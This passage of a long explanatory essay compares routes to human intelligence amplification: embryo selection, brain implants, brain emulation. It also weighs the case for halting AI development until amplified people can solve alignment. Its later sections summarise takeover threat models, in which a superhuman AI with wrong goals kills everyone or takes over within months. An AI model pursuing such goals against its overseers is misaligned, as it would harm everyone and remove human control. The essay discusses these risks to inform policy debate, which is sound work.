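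Surveys collected by EA Forum found that between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, but attitudes could change. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that IVF had similarly low approval until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then became much more popular. The birth of a healthy child might also raise approval of a stronger genetic method, though the method could be set back for decades if the first child were unhealthy.

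### The wait for children to grow up

A child conceived in 2027 and born around the start of 2028 could begin research at 22, in 2050. Most scientists do their best work years after they start. Exceptionally able children can start earlier, as the mathematician Terence Tao did (he finished his PhD at 21), but only by about five years.

The dates are later for any method that might produce people beyond the existing range, because nobody can use one yet. The last two columns assume that a strong method is ready by 2035, which is about when Metaculus forecasters expected the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm:

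| | Embryo selection now | Strong method used widely from 2035 | Strong method used widely after the first children reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception | 2027 | 2035 | 2046 |
| Start of research, at 22 | 2050 | 2058 | 2069 |
| Age 30 | 2058 | 2066 | 2077 |

The last column shows the most responsible schedule, but even ten years may not be long enough. Lin and Plomin found that their score predicted almost nothing in infancy and only a modest amount in childhood. Doctors might recognise a serious illness within months, but nobody could be confident about the gain in adult intelligence until the first children were nearly adults.

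The assumed date of 2035 may also be too early. In an analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, Branwen reported that researchers had begun to talk about making eggs from ordinary cells within five or ten years. They still cannot do it reliably with human cells. Branwen thought repeated selection was more than ten years away and might take decades.

tsvibt accepts the wait on the grounds that there is probably time before AGI. Anyone who expects AGI in the 2030s would need a method that works on people who are already adults.

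## Whether brain implants or brain emulation could be faster

Brain implants and brain emulation would both avoid the wait for a child to grow up. A surgeon can put an implant into a scientist who has already finished her training, and an emulation of her would start with everything she knew. Implants are much further along than emulation. More than 30 people use one company's device, but so far implants mostly restore lost abilities. For emulation, researchers have mapped complete brains only in small animals such as worms and flies.

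### The argument for merging with AI

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues for implants mainly on grounds of speed. He says that people are already partly merged with machines, since they use their phones to store and look up information. In his view, the weak point is the connection, because people read quickly but type slowly with their thumbs. If AI comes to think far faster than people, he argues, people will need a direct link to contribute usefully to a conversation with it. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes his prediction that the output of Neuralink's first product will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

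Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that people had already begun to merge with machines, because phones and social media were steering what they did and felt. The merge could continue through electrodes or through close friendship with a chatbot. Altman expected superhuman AI to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. He thought a merge was probably the best outcome because it would put people and AI on the same side, whereas two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict.

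Neither argument implies that implants will produce superhuman intelligence before AI does. Musk and Altman both assume that AI will become extremely capable, and they propose merging as a way to live with it. Altman's argument also requires humans and AI to have the same goals, which a fast connection alone would not ensure.

Altman later co-founded Merge Labs to develop such a connection. The company aims to link people with AI to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Gülen's *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (2026) reports that OpenAI was the largest investor. OpenAI said brain interfaces could give people "a more direct way to express intent", according to TechInformed's *openai backs merge labs in 250m seed round led by sam altman*.

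Merge Labs hopes to avoid brain surgery by using ultrasound. That would matter a great deal for amplification, because few healthy people would accept brain surgery for a modest benefit. But the skull distorts ultrasound, and existing ultrasound methods mostly detect changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more. The company calls its work a long-term mission (Chowdhry, 2026, *Merge Labs*).

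### What implants can do in 2026

Neuralink's implant records from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. In the first patient, a robot inserted more than a thousand electrodes, according to WBHM's *Click, speak, move*. The electrodes pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons while the patient tries to move a hand. Software learns which patterns of pulses go with which movements, and can then move a cursor when the patient tries again.

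The number of Neuralink users is growing, though more slowly than the company planned. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Engadget, 2026) reports more than 30 by late November, when the company got permission for a large trial in people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them. Trials of this kind usually come before approval for sale. In an earlier plan for investors, Neuralink had expected 117 users by the end of 2026, according to *Neuralink statistics* on the fan site ElonX.

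Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. Someone who picks the right square from a grid of 1,024 once a second achieves about 10. The company's record is 11.32, which it says is better than most able-bodied people can do. According to CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), laboratories use different tasks and formulas, so their figures are not directly comparable.

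Other implants turn attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with errors in 5.8% of words. ifeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that the company had not said what the test involved or whether the performance lasted. Two university teams had reported similar speeds in 2023:

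| Activity | Speed |
|---|---|
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 bits per second |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.32 bits per second |
| Typing with imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | Up to 40 words per minute |
| Attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 words per minute |
| Attempted speech, Neuralink, 2026 | 75 words per minute |
| Attempted speech, University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 words per minute |
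| Ordinary speech | About 160 words per minute |

The mouse and typing figures come from Neuralink's own review of its first two years, as reported in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink's speech result improved mainly on the accuracy of the Stanford system, which got almost a quarter of words wrong. The best evidence that such a device can work in daily life comes from the University of California, Davis. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who works full time and used one at home for about two years without researchers present.

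A rival company, Paradromics, advertises that its implant transferred more than 200 bits per second in tests, 10 to 20 times the rate in Neuralink's trials. But the subjects were sheep, according to a conference poster by Paradromics (2026). Researchers played sounds to them and worked out from activity in the auditory cortex which sounds they had heard. This is a fair test of how much information the electrodes can pick up, but it leaves out the time a person needs to decide what to say, which no electrode shortens. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first human participant had used the device to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

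The implants also seem reasonably safe so far, although most of the evidence comes from the companies that make them. Many of the threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after the company changed its methods, and the company reports no serious harm from the device.

### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

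All these participants had paralysis or had lost the ability to speak clearly. An implant can help them enormously because their motor cortex still produces commands that no longer reach the muscles. In a healthy person those commands reach the muscles, so an implant that reads them adds much less. TechYes' *Neuralink bcis bet* quotes a sceptic who calls it a "false assumption" that implants will decode the brain faster than people can already type or move.

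Neuralink has also let participants call up an AI agent through the implant. This gives people who can't speak or type access to a powerful tool, but a healthy person can get the same help by talking to a phone.

Reading a person's inner speech might be somewhat faster, because the person wouldn't have to move their mouth or pause for breath. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported that an implant could detect inner speech in people with speech impairments. But inner speech still comes one word at a time, and thinking of the right words often takes longer than saying them. For output to "vastly exceed" ordinary speech, an implant would probably have to transmit something other than words.

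The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister question whether people could transmit much more than they already do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimated that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second in activities from typing to memorising playing cards, although their senses take in perhaps a billion. They concluded that a telephone would serve Musk as well as an implant. The exact number depends on the method, since theirs gives about 13 bits per second for ordinary speech, whereas Paradromics cites an estimate of 39. On either figure, the main limit seems to be how fast people think, as Bostrom also argued about implants.

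Under Licklider's limit, speeding up output would help little. If a researcher spends a tenth of her working time typing and dictating, an implant that made both instantaneous would let her do about 11% more work (1 ÷ 0.9).

No implant is known to have made a healthy person better at reasoning. Neuralink's trials could not detect such an effect, because they recruit patients and measure safety and control of a device. The closest results concern memory. In 2018 an American team recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, while epilepsy patients performed a memory task. The team then stimulated the hippocampus with patterns based on the activity recorded during successful attempts, which raised the patients' scores by about a third. All of the patients already had electrodes in place for medical reasons, and many people with epilepsy have poor memories. The experiment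 is a good reason to expect treatments for memory loss, but it doesn't show that stimulation can improve memory or reasoning in healthy people.

### What a thinking implant would need

tsvibt thinks an implant would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, and existing devices provide fewer than 10,000. The million is a guess based on how heavily the human brain relies on long-distance wiring. The gap is still very large, since Neuralink's current device has about a thousand electrodes.

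Forecasts of when implants might reach a million channels vary widely. McGill, in *2026 Annual Report*, says that Neuralink's roadmap calls for more than 10,000 channels by 2027 and 25,000 by 2028. At the same growth rate of two and a half times a year, the number would reach a million around 2032. But the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a thousand to a million would take ten doublings, or about 70 years. Neuralink will probably beat the historical trend, though its record on patient numbers is a reason to doubt the roadmap.

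More electrodes also do more damage. According to tsvibt, current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. If each one killed ten, a thousand electrodes would kill 10,000 neurons, which a brain with 86 billion can easily spare. A million would kill 10 million. That is still only about 0.01% of the total, but the losses would be concentrated around the electrodes, in the areas the surgeon hoped to improve. Bleeding and scarring could add to the damage.

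An implant that helps with thinking would have to write to the brain as well as read from it. An electrode's current usually affects many neurons at once, which is much cruder than the signal from one neuron to another. Natural connections also carry feedback in both directions, and tsvibt suspects the brain may need this feedback to learn.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows what to send. Engineers can test a speech implant by asking a participant to attempt a particular sentence and checking the software's output against it, but a half-formed idea about a proof gives them no correct answer to check against. A programmer would have to write code that takes signals from a mathematician's neurons and returns something those neurons can use, and tsvibt points out that we have no idea how to write it.

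The brain might learn by itself to use a new signal, as Vinge hoped. Deaf people with cochlear implants often learn to understand speech through about twenty electrodes, even though the signal is very different from natural hearing. But a cochlear implant uses nerves that already carry sound, and speech is full of patterns the brain knows how to use. Nobody has found an equivalent signal that would supply the brain with ready-made reasoning.

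### Connecting brains to one another

Connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue could avoid the need to write this code, since neurons already know how to use signals from other neurons. tsvibt describes two main versions:

| Link | Possible benefit | Connections needed, by tsvibt's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Between distant areas of one brain | Faster communication than natural nerve fibres allow | More than a million |
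| Between two people's brains | Some of the benefit of thinking with two brains | Perhaps a hundred times fewer |

The first idea is based on anatomy. Long-distance nerve fibres and their insulation take up about half the human brain, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. They use a lot of space and energy, so evolution would probably not have kept them unless communication between distant areas was very useful. Metal wires or optical fibres could carry the same signals much faster. This is a good reason to think better connections might help, though the extra wiring in larger brains may only compensate for the longer distances.

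A link between two people could become possible much sooner, because 10,000 connections is within a few years of Neuralink's roadmap. It might let people share ideas they can't yet put into words. But two colleagues can already talk, draw and write to each other, so the link would have to improve on methods people have refined for thousands of years. tsvibt is not sure it would improve philosophical problem-solving much.

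Simple links between brains already exist. In a 2018 experiment at the University of Washington, two people watched a game and decided whether to rotate a falling block. Caps on their heads detected each decision, and a magnetic coil passed it to a third person, who saw either a flash of light or no flash. The third person could not see the whole game, but the groups made the right move about 81% of the time. Each message contained one bit and took many seconds to send, so speaking would have been faster.

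Even if someone built a useful brain-computer link, users might need years to learn to think with it, and regulators would want years of safety data before allowing it in healthy people.

### How emulation would work

Brain emulation would avoid the question of what to send to a brain, because it aims to copy the whole brain. Bostrom divided the process into three stages, summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 guide to his book. The first is scanning. With current methods, technicians preserve the brain, cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a sheet of paper, and photograph each one with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so the subject would have to be dead already or willing to die.

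The second stage turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the points where it passes signals to other neurons. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome. Researchers then have to estimate how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how each neuron responds to its inputs. In the third stage, a computer runs the model with a real or simulated body through which it can perceive and act.

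How suddenly emulations arrive would depend on which stage succeeds last. If researchers had an accurate model but lacked computing power, the first emulations would be slow and expensive, and people would have years to prepare. If fast computers were already plentiful when researchers finished the model, its owners could run many fast copies almost immediately.

### Maps and simulations so far

Researchers finished the first connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. Since then they have mapped much larger nervous systems, but a human brain is still about 600,000 times as large as the fly brain mapped in 2024:

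| Connectome | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 neurons |
| Brain of a female fruit fly | 2024 | About 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | 2025 | About 166,000 neurons |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses |
| Whole human brain | None yet | About 86 billion neurons |

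The mouse project was especially useful because its researchers had recorded activity from tens of thousands of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what each neuron did with how it was connected.

The most convincing simulation of a whole brain is based on the fly connectome. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the same very simple electrical model for every neuron and took the connections between neurons from the connectome. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which neurons take part in grooming the antennae, and most of the predictions they tested held up in living flies. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a simulated body that could walk, groom and feed, though other software computed the detailed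 leg movements.

These results show that a wiring map can explain some reflexes even when the model of each neuron is crude, but they aren't evidence that anybody has reproduced a particular fly, including what it had learned.

A larger simulation can be less like an emulation. In 2025 researchers in the United States and Japan used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's entire cortex, with nearly 10 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. They built the simulation from typical cell types and average patterns of connection, not from a scan of one mouse, and it didn't control any behaviour. It is good evidence that computers can handle models of this size, but a simulated cortex won't think if its connections are wrong.

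### What a wiring map leaves out

A map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to emulate it. Biologists have had the wiring map of the roundworm C. elegans for forty years, yet they still can't predict everything the worm does. The map doesn't show how strong each synapse is, or the effects of the many chemicals that act on neurons without passing through a synapse.

tsvibt's main objection to emulation concerns time. Neuroscientists understand a fair amount about what happens in a neuron within a second, when it receives signals and fires. They know much less about processes that take more than about five seconds. During learning, synapses grow stronger or weaker, neurons switch genes on and off, and new connections form over hours or days. A scan captures the results of these processes at one moment, but not the rules that would change them next.

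An emulation without those rules might resemble Henry Molaison, a patient who lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests, but soon forgot what he had talked about. An emulated mathematician with the same problem might give clever answers to short questions, but she couldn't develop a theory over a year.

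Researchers could try to fill the gaps by adjusting the model until it behaves properly, but tsvibt thinks this could produce a mind with distorted values. The areas beneath the cortex are especially important for motivation and contain more varied structures, so they need more scientific work than the cortex does. A team in a hurry might get the reasoning right first and guess at the rest.

Researchers still disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. The physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to include individual molecules, which would make it infeasible. The fly results suggest that much less detail is enough for simple behaviour, but they involve hardly any learning.

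### Cost, dates and help from AI

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, put the cost of recent connectomes at roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map one for about $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost ten-thousandfold, to around one cent per neuron. If the cost halved every two years, this would take until the early 2050s, and researchers would still have to build a working model from the map.

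Older forecasts gave similar dates. Bostrom thought the technologies needed for brain emulation might be ready very roughly by the middle of the century. In 2014 Anders Sandberg combined uncertain estimates of progress in scanning, neuroscience and computing, and found an even chance of human emulation by about 2059, assuming it is possible.

AI is the most likely reason these dates could be too late. Tracing neurons by hand is extremely slow, and AI now does most of it. For the 2024 map of a fly brain, people mainly corrected the software's mistakes, which still took about 33 person-years. With the same amount of correction per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. Google and other groups are training AI to find and fix the mistakes too. If it becomes accurate enough, the cost of labour could fall to almost nothing.

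Microscopes would then be the main constraint. Harvard and Google researchers took 326 days to scan one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so 10,000 such microscopes would need more than a century to scan it. Faster methods are coming. Some researchers make brain tissue swell to several times its size so that cheaper light microscopes can show the connections. AI may also help design better instruments, but someone would still have to build them and prepare the tissue.

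AI can speed up brain emulation without making it arrive before AGI. Tracing neurons doesn't require general intelligence, so AI could help with it long before AGI exists. But an AI that could also discover the unknown rules by which brains learn and run the whole project would probably be close to AGI already.

### Hanson's case for emulation first

Robin Hanson has made the best-known case that brain emulations will arrive before other human-level AI. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he compares emulation to moving old software to a new computer. Programmers don't need to understand the software if they can make the new machine imitate the old one accurately. Similarly, researchers would need to know how each kind of brain cell turns inputs into outputs, but not a theory of intelligence.

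Hanson also thought that ordinary AI was progressing slowly. When he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in the previous twenty years, they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability. At that rate, the full advance to human-level ability would take two to four centuries, whereas he expected emulations within about a century.

If emulation came first, as Hanson expected, the first minds to outperform people would be copies of human minds. He imagined an economy full of emulations of a few hundred exceptionally productive workers, typically running about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. A company could copy its best engineer as often as it liked, and the economy might double in size every month or so.

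Experts disagreed about brain emulation. In a survey that *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes, 46% of participants at conferences on general AI chose it as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI, but none of the highly cited AI researchers who responded did.

Hanson's argument that emulation requires less understanding of intelligence was stronger in 2016 than it is now, because deep learning also lets developers build capable systems without a theory of intelligence. His estimate of AI's pace now looks too slow. Today's models write software and prove theorems, while the best emulations are of flies. Commercial incentives also favour AI. A half-finished AI can be worth billions of dollars if it answers questions or writes code, but a half-accurate emulation of an engineer might be unable to do any useful work. Even partial success at emulation might help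 AI more than it helps emulation, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued.

Emulation could still arrive first if governments stopped AGI development for several decades and allowed brain research to continue. Without a delay that long, Hanson's order now looks very unlikely.

### Whether an emulation would be an amplified person

Whether an emulation counts as an amplified person or an AI depends partly on what someone wants to preserve. Someone who cares about memories and character may regard an emulation as the same person on new hardware that lets them think faster, which would make it a very strong form of amplification. Someone who cares about the original body will object that the scan killed the person, and that the emulation is a company-owned program that talks like them.

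What the emulation can do matters more for forecasting. It would have the speed of software and be easy to copy, and its owners could keep enlarging it because it wouldn't have to fit inside a skull. tsvibt counts this against emulation, because even a partial success could become a major and dangerous advance towards AGI.

Supporters of emulation think it would be safer than other AI because people have long experience with human motives. A faithful copy of a kind, sensible person would probably begin as kind and sensible. But the copy might change after a thousand subjective years of work, or if an employer edited it and kept only the most obedient version. Many decent people have behaved badly once they had enough power. The argument for safety is strongest for an accurate, unmodified copy running at ordinary speed, which would be no more intelligent than the person scanned.

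## The case for delaying AI so that people can be amplified first

Some people want governments to stop AGI development until intelligence amplification has produced people capable of deciding whether, and how, to build superintelligent machines. They accept that without such a halt, AI would probably reach superintelligence first. Yudkowsky is the best-known supporter of this plan, and tsvibt has published the most detailed arguments for and against it.

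### Yudkowsky's change of plan

In 2006 Yudkowsky was working on how to make AI safe, and said he might change jobs if somebody found a better way to augment people. Nobody found one, but he became much more pessimistic about making AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, had hoped to work out the theory of a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one. In 2020 it gave up its main research programme because neither he nor Nate Soares, who helped lead the institute, had enough hope that the programme would succeed. By then AI companies were making rapid progress with neural networks that nobody understood.

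In a March 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. AI had taken more than sixty years to get as far as it had by then, and he thought that making a superhuman AI safe could well take at least half as long. He also thought researchers would get only one attempt, because a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would kill them before they could correct it.

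One purpose of such a ban would be to allow time for amplification. As tsvibt understands Yudkowsky's view, much more intelligent people might solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AGI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) calls for an international treaty. It suggests that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring, and it would outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. The book's website supports human amplification, but only alongside a halt to AI development.

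Yudkowsky's view of which route is easier hardly changed in those years. He had thought it dangerous to rely on enhanced successors, but a halt would remove that danger if it lasted until they had grown up and finished the work.

### Why more intelligent people might help

tsvibt assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first, and that solving it is extremely difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. Anyone who agrees with Amodei has much less reason to wait a generation, so people who disagree about the plan often disagree mainly about alignment.

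One of tsvibt's arguments uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 for judging objections to human enhancement. Suppose someone thinks that making people more intelligent would increase the risk of extinction. The test is to ask whether making people less intelligent would reduce it. If they think it wouldn't, they have to believe that the present level happens to be the safest one, which would be a remarkable coincidence. tsvibt admits that this isn't a proof. Laws, schools and governments have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction might be dangerous even if the present level isn't ideal.

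A stronger argument is that extra intelligence should help people who want to build a safe AGI more than people who merely want to build a powerful one. The second group can learn as engineers usually do, by building something, watching it fail and fixing it, since every failure so far has left them alive to try again. According to tsvibt, people who want to build a safe AGI can't work this way, because their first serious failure would also be their last. They have to foresee the problems in theory, which takes new ideas more than money or labour.

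This depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. If today's models fail in the same ways as an AGI would, alignment researchers get many attempts. tsvibt thinks most of the important problems will appear only in an AGI.

He also argues that amplification would weaken the motive for building AGI. People mostly justify AGI by the cures, inventions and wealth it might produce. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, fewer people would want to take the risk of building AGI, and those who did would find it harder to persuade the public. But those geniuses would not exist for decades, and some developers want money or power, which other people's discoveries wouldn't give them. tsvibt doesn't expect the effect to be very large.

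Finally, he suggests that more intelligent AI researchers would see the danger in their own work sooner. If nearly all of the most intelligent people said nobody should build AGI, the rest would find it harder to carry on. A commenter on one of his essays objected that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Recent events support the commenter. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with Amodei's call in September for slower progress. Their companies kept competing, so understanding the danger is evidently not enough to make people stop.

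### How amplification could backfire

In January 2026 tsvibt published a second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists every reason he could think of that amplification might make extinction more likely. ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" for existential risk.) He doesn't believe all of them as he states them, but says some give him real pause.

Most obviously, many amplified people would become AI researchers. The work is ambitious, technical and very well paid, and it already attracts clever people despite years of warnings. tsvibt distinguishes between large projects that scale up proven methods and small-scale research into new ones. Inspectors can find a large project by its data centre, but someone looking for new methods may need only an ordinary computer and good ideas. Small-scale research would therefore speed up the most with amplification and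 be the hardest to stop with a ban. This is a serious problem for a halt based on controlling chips, because an amplified researcher might discover how to build AGI with very few. The book's proposed ban on publishing AI research would slow this work down, but it would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

Speeding up alignment and AI research equally would not help. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If amplification doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20, so AGI still comes first and everyone has ten fewer years to live.

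tsvibt also gives reasons why AI research might gain more than alignment from extra intelligence. AI researchers can try many ideas at once and combine the ones that work. In alignment, a new idea often just rules out a possible solution, and newcomers have to learn what others have ruled out before they can contribute much. This seems to contradict his argument that extra intelligence favours the careful project. Part of his answer is that alignment benefits mainly from extremely intelligent people, whereas AI research also benefits from large numbers of moderately intelligent ones. If he is right, a method that adds 50 IQ points might reduce the risk while one that adds five slightly increases it. Embryo selection as clinics now offer it would then be on the harmful side, though its effect would be tiny.

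Amplification could speed up AI research while society's ability to restrain it through values and laws stayed about the same. Persuading the public, negotiating a treaty and getting a researcher to give up a career all take time and patience, and most of the adults who would have to do these things would not be amplified.

Amplification could also cause conflict. Countries might quarrel over who may use it and neglect their agreements on AI, or hurry to build AGI because a rival had amplified its people. AI companies might rush to finish AGI before amplified people could replace or stop them. People who had not been amplified might feel they had lost their say in the future. tsvibt adds that governments and parents who ignored a ban on amplification might be just as willing to ignore a ban on AGI.

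In his first essay he had already answered such worries in general terms. He argued that if society turns its cleverest people into AGI researchers, something is badly wrong with society, and working out how to fix it is another hard problem that needs more intelligence. This answer is too easy, because it would apply to almost any harm from amplification. The harm might also come first, since a talented 25-year-old can advance AI research long before anyone has reformed society.

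### Whether there is time

The main objection is that AGI will arrive too soon. One commenter on the second essay expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and useful amplification in about 50. The commenter assumed that one slightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before doctors tried larger changes on the next.

tsvibt replied that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop a strong genetic method within five to ten years, after which the children would have to grow up. The commenter thought this would require a country with advanced medical research and a government willing to leave the scientists alone, and suggested Singapore or Costa Rica.

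tsvibt thinks AGI could well come within ten years, but sees no good reason to be more than about 80% confident that it will come within 15. In his view, AI models do well mainly where people have supplied plenty of examples. They need far more data than a person does to learn something, and are much worse at inventing good new concepts. AGI may therefore depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

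The point about new concepts has weakened since he made it in early 2026. By October, a Claude model had found the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT without human help. METR's findings at Anthropic then led many forecasters to expect AGI sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at not far below 50%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

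thezvi also warns against plans that work only if everything happens in 2027, and tsvibt's reply needs only some chance that AGI takes longer. Suppose the chance of AGI is the same every year, and that amplified people would remove the danger either 50 years from now or, with more effort, 40 years from now. The extra effort matters if AGI would have arrived in the ten years between:

| Chance of AGI each year | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Benefit of being ready at 40 |
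|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | Almost none |

The first two rows are tsvibt's own examples. Even one percentage point would be enormously valuable if the alternative is that everyone dies. But the calculation assumes that amplified people would succeed, and anyone who expects AGI within a few years should use the last row or a more pessimistic one.

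A halt would change this calculation by lowering the yearly chance, so tsvibt sees the halt and amplification as parts of one plan. He doesn't expect a ban on AGI to last forever, because researchers would keep finding new methods and governments might lose interest. If nobody had used the time to find a lasting solution, people would face the same problem when the ban failed. He values getting amplification a year earlier about as much as making the ban last another year.

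### How long AI would have to wait

How long the halt would have to last depends on the method. These figures assume that it begins in 2027 and ends when the first amplified people start work:

| Method | First people at work | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| Today's embryo selection | 2050 | 23 years, for a gain of a few IQ points |
| Strong genetic method, with the funding tsvibt describes | 2055 to 2060 | 28 to 33 years |
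| The same, ready in 2035 but not used widely until the first children reach ten | 2069 | 42 years |
| Brain emulation | About 2059, by a 2014 estimate that gave even odds | 32 years |
| Implants with a million channels | 2032 at Neuralink's planned rate of growth, or the 2090s at the historical rate | 5 to 70 years, plus the time to find out what signals to send |
| Gene editing in adult brains | Unknown | Probably decades |

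Better software would need no halt, but nobody has shown that it can make people intelligent enough for this plan.

All the dates are early for the end of a halt, because the amplified people would still have to solve alignment. If that took them ten years, a halt to wait for a strong genetic method would last about 40 years.

A halt could start later and be shorter. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2035 and governments halted development just before then, a genetic method that produced working scientists in 2058 would need a halt of 23 years, rather than the 31 years needed if it began in 2027. But nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment. If the halt began early, governments would have to keep tightening any limit on chips, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A limit that was strict enough in 2027 might be far too generous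 by 2045.

### Help from AI, wisdom and access

Some critics would build a safe superintelligence first, because it could work out how to amplify people far sooner than human biologists could. Anyone who thinks alignment is manageable should probably prefer this order. It doesn't help people who want to delay AI because they think alignment is too hard, since building a safe superintelligence requires solving the problem they want amplified people to solve.

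Biologists could still use AI during a halt. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's models even if companies stopped building stronger ones, and that these models could still transform science and medicine. In his *Time* article, Yudkowsky even considered an exception for AI trained only on biology. If AI helped make a strong genetic method ready in 2030 instead of 2035, the 31-year halt would shrink to 26 years. AI couldn't shorten most of the remaining wait, because the children would still need time to grow up.

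Amplified people might also be no wiser or kinder than anyone else. tsvibt compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but only a three-year-old's self-control. IQ is relatively easy to measure and therefore to select for, but there is no accepted test of wisdom. One commenter called this the strongest argument against amplification.

tsvibt replies that good judgement is partly an intellectual skill, and that parents and schools could encourage the rest. Numbers might help as well. If one amplified person in a hundred also had the patience and wisdom that alignment needs, 10,000 of them would include about a hundred suitable people. The other 9,900 would be just as intelligent, however, and some of them would want to build AGI. The reply works only if a hundred wise people can solve alignment, or restrain the others, before the others succeed.

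Unequal access is the modern version of Vinge's worry about a "sinister elite". tsvibt assumes that everyone should be able to use amplification, because limiting it to people of good character would be impractical and unjust. He also argues that most people can restrain a dangerous minority only if it isn't much more capable than they are.

That is a good reason to want wide access, but it doesn't show that wide access would happen. Embryo scoring is already expensive, and a much stronger method would probably cost more. Unless governments paid, the first amplified generation would come mostly from rich families. Wide access would also give amplification to people who wanted to build AGI, so reducing inequality would make it harder to keep amplification away from AI research.

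### Who is paying for amplification

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, held a grant round for human self-enhancement and empowerment. It planned to give $2 million to $4 million, about a tenth of the $20 million to $40 million it expected to distribute across all rounds that year. The fund described enhancement, especially of intelligence, as "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book is less optimistic and says that amplified people couldn't keep pace unless somebody restrained AI.

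Applications closed on July 8. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November, but no results had appeared by early December. The fund has usually paid at least as much as it planned. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists an earlier themed round, in 2024, that distributed $4.1 million after the fund had estimated $1 million to $4 million. But even $4 million would be 2% of the lowest sum that tsvibt thought might produce a strong genetic method, and the current round also covers philosophical research and enhancements other than intelligence.

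tsvibt was one of the people chosen to recommend grants, and an organisation of his asks for donations in *a basic case for donating to the berkeley genomics project*. The appeal calls deliberate efforts to speed up strong genetic methods "very neglected". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the small size of the grant round supports him.

### Whether governments would allow a generation

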